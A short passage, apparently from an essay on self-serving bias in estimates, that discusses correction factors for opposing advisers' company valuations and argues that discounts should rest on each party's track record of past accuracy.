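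The factor of two is only a guess, and it is large compared with the biases measured in laboratory experiments. The sellers' advisers valued the company about 1.8 times as highly as the buyers' advisers did, as would happen if each side were off by a factor of about 1.3 in opposite directions. With that smaller correction, the break-even values would be about 1.2 and 0.2, and most of the disagreement would remain.

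Announcing a fixed discount would also encourage people to exaggerate to offset it, and would penalize those who had already tried to correct for their own bias. It is better to base the discount on how accurate the same people's past estimates were. If a company regularly underestimates how long it will take to fix its security, for example, outsiders have reason to distrust its other reassurances, whatever its motives.
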